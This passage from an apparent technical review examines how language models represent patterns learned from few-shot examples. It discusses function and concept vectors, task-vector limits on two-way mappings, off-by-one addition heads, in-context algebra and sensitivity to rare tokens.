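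The representation can also change direction as examples are added. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that function vectors in LLaMA 2 7B became more alike as the number of examples increased from four to ten. Early examples apparently change the vector's direction more than later ones do, as one would expect if averaging gradually removes what is specific to each example.

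*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes a stronger shift in prompts with random walks on a graph, where the model has to represent how the graph's points connect. More examples moved the activations in a direction nearly perpendicular to the part that represented the graph. That part also shifted, though less as examples accumulated. In such a task, increasing the activations along one fixed direction wouldn't reproduce the effect of more examples.

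Researchers at Anthropic have seen a related change in ordinary text. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared the features active on English paragraphs with those active on their French translations. If $E$ and $F$ are the two sets of active features, the overlap is

$$\frac{|E \cap F|}{|E \cup F|}$$

The overlap was usually higher for the last sentences of a paragraph than for the first. The trend was the opposite for unrelated English and French sentences, so a general increase in stray activations can't explain the rise. Jermyn and Gurnee think the model develops a richer understanding as it reads. That would fit a pattern representation that becomes more precise with each example, but they tested no few-shot prompts and ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. It also may not carry over to few-shot prompts because a paragraph adds new facts as it goes on, while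 further antonym pairs mostly repeat the same evidence.

A model's training affects whether it has a general representation of a pattern for examples to strengthen. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to complete one ABA or ABB group after seeing another. They averaged the activations at the third word for each rule, then subtracted the current rule's average and added the other rule's. If the network used a general representation of the rule, this should switch its answer to the one that fits the other rule.

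With varied training data, the switch worked 98% of the time. Li and Webb then changed the data so that each word appeared only in role A or only in role B. The networks still completed new prompts of the same kind almost perfectly, but the switch almost never worked. They had apparently learned which words go with which role, which made a general representation of the rule unnecessary.

Training on more rules also helped. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the switch worked in 5% of cases for networks trained on two rules and 95% for those trained on ten, measured when each network first became accurate. Networks trained on two rules developed the general representation only after much longer training.

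Li and Webb's networks developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the symbolic induction and retrieval heads found in large models. Instead, the networks gradually transformed the representations of the last two words until the right one was in position to become the output. Different models can therefore use different mechanisms to turn a general representation of a rule into an output.

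## Does the representation carry over to new formats and new patterns?

A general representation of "opposite" should still work when someone turns "hot → cold" into a quiz question or writes the pairs in French. If it doesn't, the model may have a separate representation for each way of presenting the rule. Rules that are unlikely to appear in the model's training data are a harder test, because the model probably has no existing feature for them.

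### The same relation in three formats

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors across formats in four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Each of seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, appeared as English pairs, as pairs in another language and as multiple-choice questions with four options.

They selected attention heads in two ways. One was the usual method for function vectors, which looks for heads that help restore the right answer. The other ignores the answer and looks only at how similar a head's outputs are on different prompts:

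$$\text{concept score} = \rho\,(\text{similarity of the outputs},\ \text{same relation or not})$$

Here $\rho$ is a rank correlation over all pairs of prompts. A head scores well if its output on an antonym quiz is more like its output on French antonym pairs than like its output on a plurals quiz. A *concept vector* is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs.

The two methods chose almost entirely different heads. The top five never overlapped, and the top 20 had at most four heads in common. Function vectors for the same relation were also nearly perpendicular when they came from pairs and from quizzes. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for concept vectors. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

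But two nearly perpendicular vectors can still have a direction in common. Suppose that every function vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a relation part of length 1, and that all these parts are perpendicular to each other. The similarities are then

$$\text{same format, different relation: } \frac{9}{10} = 0.9 \qquad\qquad \text{same relation, different format: } \frac{1}{10} = 0.1$$

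These invented lengths give the measured similarity of 0.90, even though every antonym vector contains the same antonym direction. So the similarities show that format makes up most of a function vector, but a smaller part could still represent the relation in every format.

Steering shows more directly what the vectors do. Opiełka and colleagues gave the models prompts with three examples of one relation, two of English-to-French translation, and then a new word. One such prompt began with antonyms and ended with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B gave "sweet" a probability of 2% and was more likely to translate the word. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

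| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English pairs | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" probably begin *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet". Function vectors from Spanish pairs pushed the larger models towards French almost as strongly as vectors from French pairs did, so this part of the vector seems to mean "answer in a foreign language".

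The concept vector is the better candidate for an abstract antonym representation, but it had little effect when the prompt was a word with no examples. It worked when the prompt already contained antonym examples that were competing with another task. Copying activations between formats again identified the function-vector heads, not the concept heads. The function vector starts the task, but it also specifies the format. These results count against a single known-rule feature that both represents the relation across formats and starts the task.

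A vector that controls the next token has to depend somewhat on format, since that token should be a bracket or a letter in a quiz but a word in a list of pairs. The search for concept heads required each head to distinguish all seven relations, so it could have missed a head that responds only to antonyms. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors may detect the task and function vectors may execute it, much like the two kinds of SAE latent in Gemma. They also consider it plausible that the concept heads are just a backup, but they didn't test either idea.

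### Instructions and examples

The instruction "Write the opposite of each word" specifies the same task as a list of antonym pairs, but gives no examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from such instructions for about 50 tasks. For comparison, they replaced each instruction with irrelevant text of similar length and probability, since an instruction has no answers to shuffle.

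In the best models, adding the resulting vector to a bare input raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The heads were mostly different from those the researchers found with examples. The top 20 heads for each kind of prompt had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. This overlap is small but larger than expected by chance, since each model has several hundred heads and two random sets of 20 would usually share one or none.

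Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding one, which could mean that they carry different information. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues found better evidence that the mechanisms differ by mixing them. They took the heads that matter for instructions and summed their average outputs on example prompts, then took the heads that matter for examples and did the same on instruction prompts. Both mixtures did worse than vectors built from matching heads and prompts, and in most cases the example heads with instruction prompts did worst.

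They claim only that their method didn't find a common representation, not that none exists. The method searches for heads that cause the right answer. A representation like the concept vector isn't easy to find that way and could exist in both kinds of prompt. The result still weakens the idea that examples and instructions activate the same antonym feature, which alone produces the answer. It also means that evidence about how models follow instructions doesn't automatically apply to few-shot prompts.

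### One function in several programming languages

Code makes it unusually easy to separate a rule from its presentation, because the same function can be written in Python, Java or Rust with very different text. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding models represent a function separately from the language it is written in.

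Their prompts each described a program and ended with the same suffix. After the model had read the prompt, they blocked its access to the description, so it had to write the program from what it had stored at the suffix. They tried this on 26 models and continued with the three that did best (two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B) and a recurrent model.

If the stored state $Z$ is roughly a sum of a function part $Z_F$ and a language part $Z_L$, then subtracting two states in the same language $\lambda$ leaves only the change of function:

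$$Z(f^*, \lambda) - Z(f, \lambda) \approx Z_F(f^*) - Z_F(f)$$

For example, to change a request for the sum of a number's digits in Rust into a request for their product, the researchers would calculate this difference in other languages, average it, and add the average to the stored state for the Rust prompt. The subtraction should remove whatever is specific to the language, as it would remove the format part in the invented function vectors above.

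These edits from other languages generally had most of the effect of edits from the same language. The researchers counted an edit as successful only if the program passed six unit tests. They could also start with a prompt that specified neither the function nor the language and add a separate edit for each. Adding a third edit, for recursion or a loop, made success much less likely. None of this worked in Pythia 6.9B, an older model with little training on code.

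These results are evidence from inside the model for a reusable representation of a known function, and the successful combinations suggest that this representation can be separated from the language. The results don't isolate a single feature, because each edit changes what attention heads can read at many layers and positions. The main tests covered only four functions, with 36 trials in most conditions, and Christensen and colleagues note that using identical descriptions across languages probably helped. Their main prompts were descriptions, but they also report that the state from a single in-context example transfers between languages, which is closer to few-shot learning.

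A model can predict text accurately without storing its information in this way. In one experiment, small transformers were trained on artificial "programs" with functions that recur across languages. When each token could attend to only eight tokens, combining a function edit with a language edit worked 99% of the time. With unrestricted attention, it worked 9% of the time, although the model predicted the text equally well. The model with unrestricted attention stored little at the suffix, so it may have kept the information elsewhere.

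### When one vector has to work in both directions

Some rules may not fit into a single vector in any format. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model has to change lowercase letters to uppercase and uppercase letters to lowercase. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* uses such two-way mappings to test its conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like one blended example.

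The argument starts from a simplified model that predicts by comparing the new input $x$ with the input of each example and adding up the answers in proportion:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

We can write "a" as (1, 0) and "A" as (0, 1). With the two examples a → A and A → a, the input "a" matches only the first example, so the prediction is (0, 1), or "A". The input "A" gives "a" in the same way.

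Now blend the two examples by averaging. The average input is (½, ½), and so is the average answer. For the input "a", the prediction becomes

$$\hat{y} = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12) \times \tfrac12 = (\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$$

which is equal parts "a" and "A". The blended example still identifies the letter but no longer indicates which case to use. More generally, a single example can only ever predict multiples of its own answer. It can therefore map $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$.

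The paper then tested Llama 7B with ten examples. The two-way versions below mix each task with its reverse.

| Task | One way: examples | One way: task vector | Two-way: examples | Two-way: task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| Verb to "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| English to Italian | 84% | 78% | 70% | 47% |
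| Present to past | 98% | 91% | 52% | 33% |

Letters give the clearest result, because the model does the two-way task perfectly from examples, while the task vector produces the right letter at a rate close to chance. The last row is less informative because the model itself does poorly on the two-way task.

Copying and antonyms were the exceptions, where the task vector reached 98% and 73%. The paper explains antonyms as the case where $y = -x$, but "hot" and "cold" have too much in common to be exact negatives. A simpler explanation is that "write the opposite" is the same rule in both directions, so the model doesn't need to distinguish two rules.

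Taken literally, the simplified model also predicts too many failures. If every prediction were a multiple of one answer, a task vector couldn't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", which it does quite well, so later layers must contribute more than the formula allows. Another possible reason for the failures is that the language model has already used the dummy input to choose a direction by the time researchers extract the vector. A vector from a prompt ending in "d →" might represent "make it uppercase" and so fail on every capital letter. Checking whether the errors depend on the dummy's case would distinguish this explanation from blending.

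If a task vector does act like an example, it can work better than a real one. In Llama 13B, a task vector alone gave 85% accuracy on grammatical tasks and 74% on translation, compared with 56% and 58% for one real example. On tasks that require factual knowledge, the two were about equal.

One response to the limitation is to use several vectors, and the paper inserts a separate one at every arrow in a prompt that also contains real examples. With four examples, accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2% without any vectors, 70.4% with one vector at the last arrow and 72.5% with a vector at all five arrows. With one example, the figures were 44.8%, 60.4% and 61.8%. The extra vectors add only one or two points, not much more than the variation between runs. Because the prompts still contained real examples, the experiment can't show that several vectors could carry a two-way rule by themselves.

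These results weaken the version of the proposal in which one direction at one position represents the whole pattern. They are compatible with two known-rule features, one for each way the mapping can run, and a later step that selects between them based on the new input.

### Off-by-one addition

In the prompt "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", the answer that fits the pattern is 7, although a model's training data almost always gives 6. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave such prompts to six models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using numbers up to 999. They kept the right answer out of the earlier answers, so the models couldn't copy it. All six learned the rule to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples.

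This behaviour shows that examples can override a very familiar rule. The models already knew how to add and how to count up by one, and only counting up by one after adding is unusual, so the behaviour doesn't show that they built a rule from nothing.

To find out how a model does this, Ye and colleagues compared off-by-one prompts with ordinary sums in Gemma 2 9B, using single digits. They used *path patching*, a form of activation patching that follows one route through the model. They replaced a head's output with its value from the ordinary prompt but let the change affect only one chosen target, such as the final output or a particular later head. If the model's preference moved from 7 back towards 6, that route had carried part of the "+1". They found three groups of heads:

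1. At the answer to each example, *previous-token heads* attend to the "=" just before it. In "1+1=3", the model has already prepared "2" at the "=", so these heads can register that the actual answer is one higher.
2. At the last "=", *function-induction heads* attend to the earlier answers and collect this information.
3. In the last two layers, *consolidation heads* seem to combine it with the rest of the computation.

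The first two groups are arranged like an ordinary induction circuit, but their heads retrieve the difference between the expected and the actual answer instead of the token "3". Ye and colleagues infer this from where the heads attend and what the patches change, so exactly what the heads retrieve is still a hypothesis.

With 16 examples, Gemma got 86% of off-by-one sums right. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six function-induction heads with outputs from prompts whose examples all followed ordinary arithmetic, accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had very little effect. The replacement outputs may have added evidence for ordinary addition as well as removing the "+1", but either way these heads determine which rule the model follows.

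They also added the heads' outputs to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", which contain no sum. One head made the next number more likely, another suppressed the original number, and a third promoted all larger digits. Only the combined output of nine heads cleanly added 1. That combined output resembles a function vector, but in Llama 2 7B the function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the heads that make up its function vectors are all before layer 20. The function-induction heads presumably come later because they operate on the result of a sum, which the model has to work out first.

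### How far the same heads generalise

Ye and colleagues then removed the same six heads in four other tasks: adding two to every sum, moving each quiz answer forward one letter, encoding letters with a Caesar cipher, and adding in base 8. Accuracy fell substantially in all four, though not to zero for the quiz and the cipher. The heads' outputs also changed with the size of the shift. One head contributed mainly to shifts of two in either direction, so the heads do more than mark a task as unusual.

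Base 8 shows the limits of this mechanism. In base 8, 60 + 16 is 76, as in ordinary arithmetic. But 25 + 16 is 43, two more than the ordinary 41, because a column carries at eight instead of ten. Even with 32 examples, Gemma mostly gave the ordinary sum. It did so in 93% of cases where that sum was correct, but also in 83% of cases where only the last digit needed changing. When both digits needed changing, it got both right only 16% of the time. It seems to have learned to add two occasionally, but not when to do it. Accuracy alone would suggest partial success at base 8, because ordinary addition gives the right answer when there is no carry.

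Off-by-one addition best supports the new-rule version of the three proposals, provided that a new rule can be a new combination of familiar parts. It doesn't support a ready-made latent for each pattern, because the same heads carry "+1", "+2" or a change of letter depending on the examples, and no single head carries the whole operation. Ye and colleagues note that all their tasks involve some kind of shift, so they don't claim that the mechanism can induce arbitrary functions.

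### Symbols without a fixed meaning

Numbers and letters have an order that a model learns in training. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, removed this fixed order by training a four-layer transformer on symbols whose meanings change from one prompt to the next. Each prompt lists products from one or more *groups*. A group is a set of elements whose multiplication table follows certain laws. Multiplying by one element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged, and each element appears exactly once in every row and column of the table.

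In the invented prompt "mm=d, mk=m, md=", the group has only the elements m, d and k. The prompt doesn't give the result of "md" or "dm". But the results in the row for "m" must all be different, and "d" and "m" are already taken, so the answer is "k". In another prompt, "k" could stand for any element of any group.

The model was nearly perfect even when neither the product nor its reverse appeared in the prompt, and it did almost as well on eight-element groups that were missing from its training. It did worse on structures that obey fewer of the group laws and failed on those that obey none. So it could handle new tables as long as they followed the general rules it had learned.

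Todd and colleagues built separate test sets for the strategies that could explain this. With 50 products in the prompt, the model's accuracy was:

| Strategy that gives the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copy the same product | 100% |
| Copy the reversed product ($yx$ for $xy$) | 98% |
| Recognise the identity element | 99% |
| Eliminate answers already taken, as above | 97% |
| Chain several products together | 60% |

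These scores measure behaviour, and several strategies can give the same answer. For copying, the researchers also looked inside the model and found that one attention head did nearly all of the copying. Patching that head's output into a prompt where copying was impossible raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head had an effect above 0.08. The head copied whatever it attended to more than 97% of the time, even when the reversed product was the wrong answer.

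Neither copying with a single head nor eliminating answers requires a feature for the particular group. The head copies whatever it finds, and elimination uses the same procedure for every table, with the entries taken from the prompt. The model therefore continues patterns it has never seen by applying general procedures to the examples. This is evidence for matching rather than a separate feature for each new pattern, although the procedures are themselves rules the model learned in training. The evidence comes from a small model trained only on this kind of problem, so a language model trained on ordinary text might not develop the same procedures.

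### Invented languages

Another way to avoid familiar patterns is to invent a language. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, wrote rules for fictional languages that go against common patterns in text, then asked GPT-4o and models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families to follow them. They collected 50 outputs per model for each rule. The outputs generally shifted in the direction the rules required, and some models exactly matched difficult translation keys. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, but performance varied a lot.

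The prompts contained no example outputs, so the results are evidence about following descriptions, not continuing a demonstrated pattern. Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and examples rely on mostly different heads, so the conclusion may not apply to patterns shown through examples. Zimmerman and colleagues didn't examine activations either. Their results make it less plausible that models can only reproduce common sequences of words, but they don't favour a pattern feature over any other mechanism that can apply a new rule.

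### Dependence on familiar tokens

Niu and colleagues found that rare tokens make patterns harder to follow by testing how well models repeated sequences of random tokens. With common words, every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights got more than 90% right. They estimated rarity from a token's number in the model's vocabulary, since common tokens usually come first. In the 12-billion-weight model, the correlation between this number and accuracy was −0.76. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training but never closed.

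Small changes to the pattern mattered as well. The largest Pythia model repeated a sequence of ten tokens almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 84% when five random tokens interrupted the sequence and to 71% when ten did. Position had an even larger effect in the task where the model has to copy one word from each line of four:

| Word to copy | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 78% | 88% |
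| Second | 22% | 40% |
| Third | 30% | 34% |
| Fourth | 90% | 99% |

On the middle positions, Pythia did little or no better than the 25% expected from choosing one of the four words at random. A model with a general rule for "copy the word at position $n$" should do much better, unless it has trouble keeping track of positions. Pythia's success on the first and last words probably depends on simpler cues, such as the start of a line or the arrow right after the last word.

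This evidence is all behavioural, so it doesn't show what causes the weakness. A model could represent the rule well but represent rare tokens poorly because they appeared less often in training. To test this, researchers could extract a task vector from prompts with common tokens and add it to prompts with rare ones. If accuracy recovered, the model would have had trouble inferring the rule from rare tokens; otherwise, the trouble would more likely be in applying the rule to them.

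Niu and colleagues report that during training, the part of the residual stream that carries the answer first takes up more dimensions and then fewer, and that models get better at in-context learning as different tasks come to use a common subspace. This suggests that tasks share a mechanism for delivering answers, which several patterns could use without sharing a feature for the rule.
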